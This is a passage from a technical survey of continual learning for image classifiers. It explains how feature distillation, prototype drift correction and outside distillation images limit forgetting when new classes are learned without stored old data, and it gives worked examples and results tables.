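where the outer bars add up the absolute differences. The student can change its channels in any way that keeps the evidence for the old class in the same places. Two very different sets of features can produce the same map, so the method adds label distillation to preserve the answers themselves. It takes more computation than the other two because each map requires a partial backward pass.

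### Protecting only what the old classes use

A second group of methods protects only some directions in feature space. *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning* (Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues, 2017) finds the important directions with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input to a short code and then reconstructs it. After each task, while the task's images are still available, an autoencoder is trained on their features. Its reconstructions must resemble the original features and still be classified correctly by the task's classifier, so the code keeps the information used for classification.

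On the next task, the trainer records the codes of the new images before training and penalises changes to them:

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{2} \left\| \sigma(W f(x)) - \sigma(W f_{\text{old}}(x)) \right\|^2$$

Here $W$ holds the encoder's weights and σ is the sigmoid function. The code has 100 numbers for most tasks and 300 for ImageNet, while AlexNet has thousands of convolutional features, so most changes to the features barely affect the code. The trainer must keep one encoder per old task, each taking about 3 MB, compared with 250 MB for the whole network.

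Rannen Triki and colleagues added this loss to LwF to make it less dependent on new data resembling the old. They started with a network trained on ImageNet and taught it to classify scenes, birds or flowers, with the task known at test time. Adding the autoencoder reduced forgetting consistently, but only slightly. On average, ImageNet accuracy fell by 10.3 points with fine-tuning, 1.9 with LwF and 1.0 with the autoencoder. Compared with fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task was 0.4 points lower with the autoencoder, 0.2 lower with LwF and 4.5 lower with a frozen network. When the first task was the small flower dataset, the autoencoder cut the average drop in accuracy on that task from 3.6 points to 2.4.

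They also found that during later training on birds, the flower features first moved away from their original values, because the loss on the new labels dominated, and then gradually came back. Stopping training early could therefore hurt performance on the old task more than training to the end.

EFC finds the important directions from the final layer, without training another network. If $w_y$ is the weight vector for class $y$ and $p_y$ its predicted probability, the gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the features is $g_y = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k$. The empirical feature matrix averages the products of these gradients over the images of the latest stage, and the loss uses it to weigh each change $\delta = f(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)$:

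$$E = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \sum_y p_y \, g_y g_y^\top \Big], \qquad L = \delta^\top (\lambda E + \eta I)\, \delta$$

The first term approximates how much the change would alter the old predictions. The second is the plain squared distance with a small weight, which limits drift in the other directions. Magistri and colleagues set λ = 10 and η = 0.1.

Suppose the features have two dimensions, and the final-layer weights are (1, 0) for cat and (−1, 0) for dog. Only the first feature affects the choice between cat and dog. A photograph of a cow has teacher features (0, 1), so both logits are 0 and both probabilities are 0.5. For this image, the matrix $E$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The table compares two possible changes.

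| Student's features | Probability of cat | Squared distance | Distance along the first feature only, squared | EFC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 0.98 | 4 | 4 | 40.4 |

The plain distance penalises both changes equally. The projected distance allows the first, which leaves the old classifier's output unchanged and might help separate cows from horses.

The number of protected directions is at most one less than the number of classes, because only differences between class weights matter. After ten classes, EFC strongly protects at most 9 of a ResNet-18's 512 directions. Magistri and colleagues tested the effect of adding random noise to the features. Noise in the protected directions changed the predictions sharply, while noise in the others had no effect, which confirmed that those other directions are unimportant to the old classes. For 512 features,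 the matrix takes about 1 MB at four bytes per number, regardless of the number of classes.

Backward Feature Projection, by Gu and co-workers (2023), only requires that the student's features still contain the teacher's, up to a linear map:

$$L = \| A f(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x) \|^2$$

The matrix $A$ is learned along with the network and can be discarded after the stage. If a weight vector $w$ separated cats from dogs in the old features, then $A^\top w$ does so in the new ones, since $w \cdot A f(x) = (A^\top w) \cdot f(x)$. The student can therefore rotate, stretch or mix its features without losing an old boundary. However, the final layer has to learn the new weights through replay.

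The linear map limits which new features the student can learn. If the teacher's features already vary in all 512 dimensions, $A$ has to be invertible, and a linear classifier can do no more with the student's features on the new images than with the teacher's. The student can add new features only in dimensions that the teacher left unused. A nonlinear map is less restrictive. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* compared the two as part of a larger method, and replacing a small two-layer network with a linear map lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.5 points with ten stages and 4.2 with twenty. The two-layer network also had many more parameters, which may account for some of the difference.

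### Comparison with label distillation and weight penalties

Smith and colleagues compared the main techniques that store no old data. They tested label distillation, feature distillation and two penalties on changes to the network's weights. The L2 penalty treats all weights alike, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to a weight more if the old predictions are sensitive to it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten stages, with per-class sigmoids instead of a softmax, and chose the loss coefficients on a short sequence of stages. They ran everything twice, once from random weights and once from weights pre-trained on ImageNet.

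Plain feature distillation failed on its own because nothing protected the final layer. It finished at 8.2%, about the same as training with no defence (8.6%). The table shows what each technique contributed when added to label distillation. Forgetting here is the average loss of accuracy on old stages when the network is told the stage.

| Added to label distillation | Accuracy, from scratch | Forgetting, from scratch | Accuracy, pre-trained | Forgetting, pre-trained |
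|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.2 | 27.2 | 26.6 | 34.3 |
| Feature distillation | 19.1 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| EWC | 22.7 | 7.8 | 31.1 | 12.2 |
| L2 penalty | 21.6 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 15.0 |

When the network was trained from scratch, every addition lowered accuracy. The weight penalties reduced forgetting but left the network less able to learn new classes. With pre-training, the network needed less plasticity because its features already suited the new classes, and the weight penalties became the best options. All the results remained far below the 56.2% reached by joint training from scratch.

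Feature distillation lowered accuracy in both cases. Smith and colleagues conclude that it did not reduce forgetting, but with pre-training, forgetting fell from 34.3 to 25.3 points when the network was told the stage and rose from 3.9 to 7.5 when it had to choose among all classes. The loss apparently preserved distinctions within each stage but made the stages harder to tell apart. The exact figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 12.4% instead of 19.1% for feature distillation from scratch. The ranking is the same in both tables.

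The L2 penalty also did well on a larger pre-trained network, an image transformer that learned 200 classes of drawings, graffiti and other unusual images in ten stages. Smith and colleagues updated only its attention layers. The penalty reached 76.1%, compared with 66.7% for label distillation, 64.7% for EWC and 77.1% for joint training. It probably beat EWC partly because it holds the network near its pre-trained weights from the first stage, while EWC begins at the second.

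Thandiackal and colleagues think feature distillation is weak because matching features on current images is only a relaxed form of freezing, which gives the network no reason to learn new features and doesn't reliably stop the features of old images from changing. They tested a network that replayed generated features and used feature distillation on current images. It forgot early and finished far behind their main method. They attribute this partly to the distillation hindering the learning of new features, but the network also couldn't use image augmentation on the replayed data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

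The paper's main method, Genifer, applies the same squared distance to generated images of old classes. A generator learns to produce images that give rise to the same internal features as real ones, even if they don't look realistic. On 200 bird species, with 100 learned in the first stage and the rest over ten more, Genifer reached 61.2% with feature distillation and 56.8% without it. The loss is therefore useful when the images produce internal features similar to those of the old data. Genifer has to store a generator and its training network, which together take up about 70 MB, and training the classifier and generator takes one to four hours per stage on an A100.

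### Prototypes and why they drift

Even when the features are well preserved, the classifier still needs a boundary between cats and cows. Exemplar-free methods usually get one from prototypes, the average feature vectors of the old classes. They either assign each input to the class with the nearest prototype, as iCaRL does, or use the prototypes to train the final layer. Many also store each class's covariance matrix, which describes how its features vary together. The trainer can then draw artificial feature vectors around the prototype and mix them with real features of the new classes.

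A prototype goes out of date when the extractor changes. Suppose the features of cat photographs average (3, 1), and training on cows changes the extractor so that the same photographs now average (4, 1). The stored prototype is still (3, 1), so cats may now lie closer to another class's prototype. iCaRL would recompute the average from its exemplars, but an exemplar-free method has no stored cat photographs to run through the new extractor.

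Semantic drift compensation (SDC), a method from 2020, estimates the movement from new images. The trainer measures how far each new image's features moved during the stage, $\delta_i = f(x_i) - f_{\text{old}}(x_i)$, and shifts the prototype $\mu$ by a weighted average:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\sum_i w_i \delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Images closer to the prototype in the old feature space get larger weights. If a calf image near the cat prototype moved by (1, 0) and has a weight of 0.9, and a distant horse image moved by (0, 1) and has a weight of 0.1, the prototype moves from (3, 1) to (3.9, 1.1).

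EFC uses the same formula but gives more weight to images that the old classifier would treat like the prototype. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal stages, this update raised final accuracy from 39.3% to 43.6%. When the first stage had 50 classes, features moved less and the gain was 2.6 points.

### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

EFC trains the final layer on its prototypes throughout each stage but corrects them only at the end. EFC++ therefore first trains the extractor on the new classes with the feature-matrix loss, then corrects the prototypes, and finally freezes the extractor and trains the final layer on balanced samples from all classes. Magistri and colleagues report that this improves on EFC, whose accuracy had declined fastest on the earliest classes.

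BiCyc, the method in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, learns how the whole feature space moves. During each stage it trains two small networks on the new images. $D$ maps new features back to old ones, and $A$ maps old features forward to new ones:

$$L = \| D(f(x)) - f_{\text{old}}(x) \|^2 + \| A(f_{\text{old}}(x)) - f(x) \|^2$$

The first term is a loose form of feature distillation that limits how much the extractor changes. The second trains only $A$, which later maps the old prototypes and covariances into the new space. Performance dropped sharply when the second term's gradient was allowed to reach the extractor. A further loss penalises any difference between a vector and the result of mapping it to the other space and back. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, the two-way loss raised final accuracy from 46.8% to 49.4%, and both losses together raised it to 50.6%.

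*Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (APR; Honda, 2025) creates substitutes for the missing images. For each old class, APR picks the 200 new images whose old features are closest to the class's prototype. During training, it repeatedly adjusts their pixels to move the teacher's features even closer to the prototype. For example, an altered image of a cow might still look like a cow covered in noise, but the teacher's features for it resemble those of a cat. APR then applies label distillation to both the altered and unaltered images, and discards the altered ones after each step. After each stage, it uses similar altered images to correct the prototypes and covariances.

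The table gives the final accuracy (%) that each study measured on CIFAR-100, split into ten equal stages. ADC and AdaGauss are drift-correcting methods from 2024.

| Method | *Two-Way Is Better Than One* | Honda |
|---|---|---|
| LwF | 31.9 | 49.2 |
| SDC | 40.6 | 49.3 |
| ADC | 46.5 | 52.6 |
| AdaGauss | 46.8 | 53.3 |
| BiCyc | 50.6 | – |
| APR | – | 57.9 |

The columns are not comparable, because the two LwF results differ by 17 points. Honda's version used stronger augmentation and a high distillation weight. Against it, SDC's lead of almost nine points disappears and AdaGauss's shrinks from 15 points to 4. Some of the reported progress in drift correction may therefore reflect poorly tuned baselines. Joint training reached 78.7% in Honda's tests, so a gap of about 21 points remains.

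On CIFAR-100, BiCyc beat the best earlier method by 0.4 points over ten stages and by 1.7 points over twenty. It also forgot less than AdaGauss, losing an average of 13.5 points instead of 16.7. On bird species learned in twenty stages from a pre-trained network, EFC did better than BiCyc, scoring 46.1% against 43.7%. Pre-trained features change little during later stages, so there is less drift to correct.

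Honda's tests suggest that APR gains more from correcting the stored statistics than from adjusting pixels, although Honda calls the pixel adjustments the main source of the gains. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 62.9% with the full method, 60.5% without the altered images during training, and 56.5% without the correction afterwards. The full method took 31 hours to train, compared with 20 for AdaGauss and 3 for FeCAM, which freezes the extractor.

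Methods that store no images don't always save space either. Covariance matrices for 90 classes with 512 features take 94 MB, as much as 627 uncompressed ImageNet crops, or about seven per class. Honda compressed them to 3 MB, losing 0.2 points. Freezing is also still hard to beat when the first stage is large. On Tiny ImageNet, with half of the 200 classes in the first stage and the rest split across ten more, FeCAM finished at 53.5% and APR at 48.6%.

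## Why distillation can resist new classes when the data shift

The distillation loss grows whenever the student's outputs on a new image move away from the teacher's. This protects old abilities with little downside when the new images resemble the old ones, but when they differ, it can hinder the learning of new classes without stopping the network from forgetting old ones.

Rannen Triki and colleagues measured both effects. They took one network trained on ImageNet and another trained on ImageNet and then on flowers, and trained each further on scenes or birds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the task known at test time.

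| First task, then new task | New task, fine-tuning | New task, LwF | Points LwF lost on the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then scenes | 65.0 | 65.0 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, then birds | 59.0 | 58.9 | 2.6 |
| Flowers, then scenes | 63.9 | 62.2 | 2.7 |
| Flowers, then birds | 57.5 | 52.2 | 4.4 |

When a network trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird, then learned a bird task, distillation barely reduced performance on the new task. When the network had first been trained on flowers, distillation reduced performance on birds by more than five points, and the network also forgot more of its original task. A worse starting point alone does not explain the difference, because fine-tuning on birds worked nearly as well from the flower network as from the ImageNet network.

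Four mechanisms can contribute to distillation's resistance to new classes, and fixing one may not fix the others. Distillation matches the teacher on images that don't represent the old classes, its gradients can oppose those of the new labels, and it doesn't compare old classes with new ones. In many image networks, it also penalises a difference in normalisation unrelated to the old classes.

### Matching the teacher on the wrong images

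Let $x_1$ be an old image with label $y_1$, and $x_2$ a new image. Let $h(x)$ be the student's outputs for the old classes and $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ the teacher's. Joint training would include the loss $\ell(h(x_1), y_1)$, but the trainer no longer has $x_1$, so distillation uses $\ell(h(x_2), h_{\text{old}}(x_2))$ instead.

Rannen Triki and colleagues point out that distilling on new images makes two substitutions. It replaces the old labels with the teacher's outputs, which is reasonable if the teacher classified the old images accurately. It also replaces the old images with new ones, which is safe only if the two sets come from related distributions. They argue that the information lost depends on how much the distributions differ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

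They also derive a bound on the error. It assumes that the network and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the input can cause only a proportionally small change in the output. The gap between the two losses is then at most

$$K_1\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| + K_2\|y_1 - h_{\text{old}}(x_1)\| + K_2\|h_{\text{old}}(x_1) - h_{\text{old}}(x_2)\|$$

where $f$ gives the student's features and $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constants. The second term is the teacher's error on old images. The third is the difference between the teacher's outputs on old and new images. Neither changes during the new training, so no choice of λ can reduce them. Only the first term depends on the student, and the autoencoder method from the same paper tries to limit it. Each further task adds another difference of this kind.

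When the bound is large, a low distillation loss on new images no longer guarantees good performance on old ones. Distillation may still work, because the true gap may be much smaller than the bound.

*Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) gives the example of a network that can recognise whales and several land animals and must then learn new classes that are all land animals. The teacher gives every new image a near-zero probability of being a whale. The student learns to match these probabilities and becomes biased against whales, even though it agrees perfectly with the teacher on every image it sees.

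In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) measured what a student fails to learn when some kinds of images are missing from the distillation data. Their student learned from a large pre-trained teacher to tell women from men, using only photographs of young blonde women and of older men who weren't blond. The test photographs covered all eight combinations of sex, age and hair colour. Student and teacher disagreed on 2,351 test photographs, 96% of which showed combinations missing from the training images. In a similar test with land and water birds against different backgrounds, they disagreed on 828 images, 94% of which showed missing combinations.

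Six of the eight combinations were missing from the face training set, so a high percentage was likely anyway. But the student also agreed with the teacher less often within the missing groups. The teacher could classify those photographs, but the student didn't learn to do this from other images.

### How the two gradients oppose each other

Suppose a network knows cats, dogs and rabbits and is now learning cows. On a photograph of a cow, the target for every old class is zero, so the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to an old logit $o_i$ is $s_i$, the probability of that class in a softmax over all four classes. Training therefore lowers all the old logits, and the highest falls fastest.

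For distillation, let $p'_i$ be the teacher's probability in a softmax over the old classes only, and $q'_i$ the student's, both at temperature $T$. The loss is $-\sum_j p'_j \log q'_j$. The derivative of $\log q'_j$ with respect to $o_i$ is $(1 - q'_i)/T$ when $j = i$ and $-q'_i/T$ otherwise. Adding up the terms, and using the fact that the teacher's probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial o_i} = \frac{q'_i - p'_i}{T}$$

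*A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) sets out the same derivation. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so these gradients add up to zero over the old classes. Softmax distillation can therefore raise one old logit relative to another, but it can't raise them all together. The gradients of the ordinary loss add up to the total probability of the old classes, so that loss pushes all the old logits down together.

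Suppose the teacher's logits for the old classes are 2, 1 and 0, and training has lowered the student's to −3, −4 and −5. Both networks give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when the softmax covers only these classes. The table shows the gradients at this point, with the student's cow logit at 0 and the temperature at 1. A positive gradient lowers the logit and a negative one raises it.

| Loss | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
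|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on the label "cow" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Distillation with one softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distillation with per-class sigmoids | −0.83 | −0.71 | −0.49 |
| Squared error on the logits | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Softmax distillation does not penalise the fall in the old logits, whereas the sigmoid and squared-error losses penalise it strongly and so conflict directly with the new label. The network can still learn cows by raising the cow logit and leaving the others where they were, but these two losses rule out the other way of lowering the new loss, which is to lower the old logits.

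Softmax distillation also resists slightly while the old logits are falling. At their starting values of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary loss pushes them down with gradients of 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. The cat logit, the largest, falls fastest, so its lead over the others narrows, and distillation opposes this narrowing.

Raising the temperature doesn't change the basic result. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, derived the gradient at very high temperatures, with the loss multiplied by $T^2$. If $d_i$ is the student's logit minus the teacher's and there are $K$ classes, the gradient approaches

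$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(d_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j d_j\Big)$$

In the example, every $d_i$ is −5, so their average is also −5 and the gradient is still zero. In the experiments on compressing networks, the teacher's logits summed to almost zero, but the sum of the student's logits moved further from zero as the temperature rose.

A trainer who wants to match logits without fixing their overall level can first subtract each network's average logit from its logits. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) uses a similar correction, because networks that give the same probabilities can have very different logits.

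The trainer can also remove the conflict at the output by computing the ordinary softmax over the new classes only, as Honda does. The loss on the new labels then has no gradient with respect to the old logits, whichever distillation loss the trainer uses.

### Conflict through shared features

Even when the two losses don't conflict at the output, they can still conflict inside the network, because the old and new logits depend on the same features. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) separates the gradient for the network's weights θ into two parts. For distillation by squared error on the outputs, it is

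$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{new}} + \lambda J^\top (o - o_{\text{old}})$$

where $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. The first part fits the new labels and the second moves the outputs back towards the teacher's. If the dot product of the two parts is negative, a step that reduces one loss tends to increase the other.

Suppose a network has two features, and the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" depends only on the first. If the network learns to tell cows from horses by changing the second feature, distillation doesn't interfere. If it has to make the first feature high for cows and low for horses, its cat and dog probabilities on these images change, and every form of label distillation resists the change. This resistance isn't useful, because cat and dog probabilities don't matter for images of cows and horses.

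Conflict of this kind is a risk and not a certainty. *Learning without Overwriting* makes the point with a second-order approximation. If an update changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the loss on an old task changes by about

$$\nabla L_{\text{task}} \cdot \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H \Delta\theta$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of that loss. The result can be positive, zero or negative, depending on the direction of the update. New classes that need the same features as the old ones may even improve them.

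The conflict becomes harder to avoid as the network runs out of spare features. *Pushing the Limits of Distillation-Based Continual Learning via Classifier-Proximal Lightweight Plugins* (2025) argues that the fixed capacity of the feature extractor limits how well any trade-off between the two losses can work. The paper therefore adds small modules near the classifier.

The distillation loss often gets more weight as old classes accumulate. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019), which introduced BiC, sets this weight to the share of old classes among all classes and gives the ordinary loss the rest. With 90 old classes and 10 new ones, the distillation loss has a weight of 0.9 and the ordinary loss 0.1. This suits a network whose old classes matter most, but when the teacher's outputs conflict with the new labels, matching the teacher counts nine times as much.

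*Exploiting Stability-Plasticity Asymmetry in Pretrained Detectors for Incremental Object Detection* (2025) compared standard distillation with a version designed to remove a structural mismatch between the teacher's and student's features. The mismatch weakened the features of old classes and interfered with learning new ones. Old features still drifted most without any distillation, so even a poorly matched teacher gave some protection.

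### No comparison between old and new classes

Being able to shift all the old logits together makes new classes easier to learn, but it also leads to recency bias. Suppose that, on a photograph of a cat, the teacher's logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit, while the student's are −3, −4 and −5, with 0 for the new class, cow. The student gives "cow" a probability of 93% and "cat" only 5%, but the softmax distillation loss is the same as if its old logits matched the teacher's exactly.

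If the student instead swapped the cat and dog logits, mistaking the cat for a dog, the distillation loss would rise by about 0.42. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019), which introduced WA, pointed out that the loss is high when the student mistakes one old class for another but can stay low when it mistakes an old class for a new one.

The LwF results in *Learning without Isolation* (2025) fit this explanation. The table shows percentage accuracy when the same classes are split into more and more stages.

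| Stages | Stage known at test time | Stage unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.6 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 76.0 | 25.8 |
| 20 | 76.4 | 15.9 |

After 20 stages, the network could still tell the classes within each stage apart, but it had become much worse at choosing between stages. The first column makes LwF look better than it is, because each stage has fewer classes to choose from as the number of stages rises. If LwF had protected the classes equally well however many stages there were, accuracy in that column should have risen by more than two points. Even so, most of the loss in the last column comes from errors in choosing between stages.

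Using sigmoids, squared error, or a softmax over only the new classes limits how far the old logits fall. None of these methods trains the network to compare old classes with new ones, because the teacher was never trained on the new classes. The new logits can therefore still end up too high or too low relative to the old ones.

The teacher may also pass on its own recency bias, as Ahn and colleagues showed in their tests of separate softmaxes. *FSC-Net* (2025) reports a similar effect in a system with a fast network and a slow one. The fast network learns each new task, then acts as a teacher while the slow one trains on replayed examples. The fast network's outputs favour the classes it has just learned, so matching those outputs reduced the slow network's margin on earlier classes. The slow network retained more when it trained on the replayed labels without distillation. The paper calls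 its gradient explanation heuristic, and the teacher is a recently trained network instead of a frozen old one, so the result is a warning about biased teachers rather than distillation in general.

Correcting the final layer solves only part of the problem. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* retrained only this layer on all the old and new data. This worked better than BiC's correction but worse than training the whole network on the same data, so the features had deteriorated too. More recent exemplar-free methods handle changes in the features and errors in the classifier separately. For example, *Semantic Shift Estimation via Dual-Projection and Classifier Reconstruction* (2025) first estimates how the old features have moved, then rebuilds the classifier from stored class statistics.

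### Diverging normalisation statistics

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range. In each channel, it subtracts the mean activation and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. During training, it takes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch and keeps running averages of both to use after training.

In ordinary distillation, the frozen teacher normalises activations using its stored averages from the old data, while the student uses those of the new batch. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on old images, but 5 and 2 on new ones. An activation of 6 becomes (6 − 2)/1 = 4 in the teacher and (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 in the student, although their weights are the same.

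With batch normalisation, a student that starts as a copy of its teacher produces different outputs from the teacher before training has changed any weights, because the two normalise with different statistics. Szatkowski and colleagues argue that gradient descent then changes the weights to compensate for this difference, which needlessly overwrites old knowledge.

Their remedy, teacher adaptation, updates the teacher's running averages on the new batches while keeping its weights frozen. They tested it on standard image sets and on two sequences with larger shifts. The fine-grained sequence draws its classes in turn from sets of human actions, aircraft, cars, birds, indoor scenes and flowers, and training starts from a pre-trained network. In the DomainNet sequence, each stage has a different visual style, such as photographs, paintings or sketches. The table gives average incremental accuracy,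 in per cent, for training without exemplars.

| Test | One softmax | With adaptation | Sigmoids | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 equal stages | 42.5 | 45.3 | 39.4 | 44.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 equal stages | 31.9 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then 25 stages of 2 | 17.6 | 26.2 | 19.1 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet-100, 10 equal stages | 54.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-100, 50 classes, then 10 stages of 5 | 57.9 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.1 |
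| Fine-grained, 6 stages of 20 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 55.8 |
| Fine-grained, 24 stages of 5 | 30.1 | 42.9 | 32.6 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet, 6 stages, from scratch | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| DomainNet, 12 stages, from scratch | 14.5 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 15.3 |
| DomainNet, 12 stages, pre-trained | 36.0 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 37.8 |

Adaptation helped most over many small stages. With one softmax, it cut forgetting in the 24 fine-grained stages from 52 points to 39. When training from scratch on DomainNet, it raised accuracy even though forgetting also rose, from 29 points to 33 over 12 stages. That gain must have come from learning the new classes better, which suggests that the mismatch had been hindering this learning.

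Szatkowski and colleagues also varied the shift directly, by adding noise to the images in every other stage of CIFAR-100. The advantage of adaptation grew with the amount of noise. This is the clearest evidence that the shift itself matters, because only the noise changed, not the classes.

The method made little difference or did harm on ImageNet-100 when the first stage contained half the classes. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that the statistics from such a large first stage already describe the whole dataset well. The method also lowered accuracy in several tests with sigmoids. They attribute this to sigmoid scores barely changing unless the logits are close to zero.

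Further tests support the idea that the statistics are responsible. Training the teacher's weights on the new data at a very low learning rate raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 27.5% to 31.4%. With the teacher's statistics fixed, the same training reached only 28.2%. Plain teacher adaptation reached 32.2%, but the network still misclassified about two thirds of the test images, so the mismatch is a real but modest part of the problem.

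Adaptation adds little computation, but the teacher has to run live. Outputs recorded before training would not reflect its changing statistics.

Networks without batch normalisation don't have this problem. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, and group normalisation compute their statistics from each input separately. A teacher and student with the same weights therefore produce the same outputs, and teacher adaptation has no stored statistics to update. The other three mechanisms still apply.

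Replacing batch normalisation isn't a good solution for a network that was designed with it. In the same CIFAR-100 tests, final accuracy fell from 28.0% to 22.8% with layer normalisation and 22.0% with group normalisation, while teacher adaptation reached 31.9%. Fixing the statistics in both networks after the first stage made training unstable.

### Finding the cause

To find out whether distillation is holding back new classes, the trainer can train several copies of the network with different values of λ, including zero, and measure how well each copy tells apart the new classes and, separately, the old ones. The invented results below show two possible outcomes, in per cent.

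| λ | Similar data: new classes | Similar data: old classes | Shifted data: new classes | Shifted data: old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 40 | 82 | 40 |
| 1 | 81 | 66 | 77 | 44 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 | 71 | 46 |
| 10 | 72 | 73 | 60 | 46 |

With similar data, setting λ to 3 lowers performance on the new classes by three points and raises it on the old ones by 31. With shifted data, the same setting lowers performance on the new classes by 11 points and raises it on the old ones by six, and a higher λ only makes performance on the new classes worse. Tuning λ isn't enough when the data shift, and the trainer needs better images for distillation.

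Plotting both losses during training helps to identify the mechanism. The distillation loss should be plotted without λ and with its minimum possible value subtracted, so that a perfect match gives zero.

| What the trainer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation loss above zero before the first update | Diverging normalisation statistics | Teacher adaptation |
| Low distillation loss, but the network confuses old classes with one another | Wrong images | Distillation on images closer to the old ones |
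| Low distillation loss, but the network labels old images as new classes | No comparison of old with new | A correction to the new logits |
| Loss on new labels stays high, and falls when λ is lower | Opposed gradients | A lower λ or a looser match |

Szatkowski and colleagues tested their method with such a plot. Adaptation lowered the distillation loss without changing the loss on the new labels.

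Measuring old-class accuracy requires some labelled old images, which an exemplar-free trainer may not have. The trainer can measure the two losses and the new-class accuracy with new data alone, and can test the whole procedure beforehand on public images with a similar shift.

### Distilling on outside images

A teacher can label any image, so the distillation images don't have to come from the new classes. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) used unlabelled images from two large collections, after removing the classes that appeared in their tests. At each stage, they sampled up to a million candidates and chose as many as there were labelled training images. They deleted these images after the stage, so the method needed no extra permanent storage.

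The table compares ways of choosing the outside images on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Every version also kept 2,000 exemplars.

| Outside images | Average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 12.1 |
| Random | 67.6 | 9.0 |
| Those the old network confidently assigns to an old class | 66.0 | 7.8 |
| 30% confident, 70% random | 68.1 | 7.7 |

Images that resembled the old classes reduced forgetting most, as expected from the argument about related distributions, but random images improved overall accuracy more. Lee and colleagues think random images help because the reference networks' predictions on them vary widely, which keeps the student from becoming overconfident on unfamiliar images.

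Lee and colleagues also found that the old network was not enough as the only teacher. With outside images, it gave 62.9% accuracy, less than their full method reached without them. The old network was not trained on the new classes, so they argue that matching it alone needlessly sacrifices accuracy on those classes. They therefore trained a second teacher on only the new classes, which raised accuracy to 67.0% and reduced forgetting from 14.7 points to 10.7.

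A third set of targets combined both teachers' outputs into probabilities over all classes. These targets supply the missing comparison between old and new classes, but they depend on a rough assumption about how to scale one teacher's probabilities against the other's. Adding them raised accuracy to the 68.1% in the table. Training also used exemplars, so these gains don't show how well outside images work alone.

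Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, tested how closely outside images need to resemble the old data. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 broad categories of five. They divided the classes into five domains, each with one class from every category, so one domain might represent large carnivores with bears and another with wolves. The student learned from three teachers in turn. All three knew a shared domain, and each also knew one domain of its own that the student never saw. The student trained without labels on the shared domain, with or without outside images.

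| Outside images | Average over the four domains | First teacher's own domain | Last teacher's own domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 41.4 | 54.9 |
| The fifth domain | 71.4 | 48.6 | 84.8 |
| Birds | 67.0 | 43.9 | 71.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 59.8 | 38.2 | 58.0 |

The benefit shrank as the images became less related, and digits gave no gain on average. Digits even appeared to do harm, but this is uncertain because their results varied by almost nine points between runs. The experiment used a sequence of teachers rather than new classes, but it isolates the effect of the distillation images better than most class-incremental tests do.

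Michel and colleagues then made the student match its own earlier version on the outside images as well. With well-chosen images, taken from the fifth domain, this protected old knowledge much better, raising accuracy on the first teacher's domain from 48.6% to 70.7%. But it still slowed the learning of new material, lowering accuracy on the last teacher's domain from 84.8% to 73.7%.

Related images don't always help either. When the teachers had learned different styles of digit and the student used ordinary distillation, adding images of Japanese characters lowered average accuracy from 73.4% to 71.8%. The added images helped only when the student also matched its earlier version.

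### Generated images and exemplars

If no suitable outside images exist, the trainer can make some. For example, Honda's method, APR, alters new images to stand in for old classes. The comparison below shows average incremental accuracy, in per cent, for APR and LwF. Both use the same ordinary final layer, so the main difference between them is the added distillation images.

| Test | LwF | APR |
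|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 stages | 63.7 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet-100, 10 stages | 69.5 | 70.9 |
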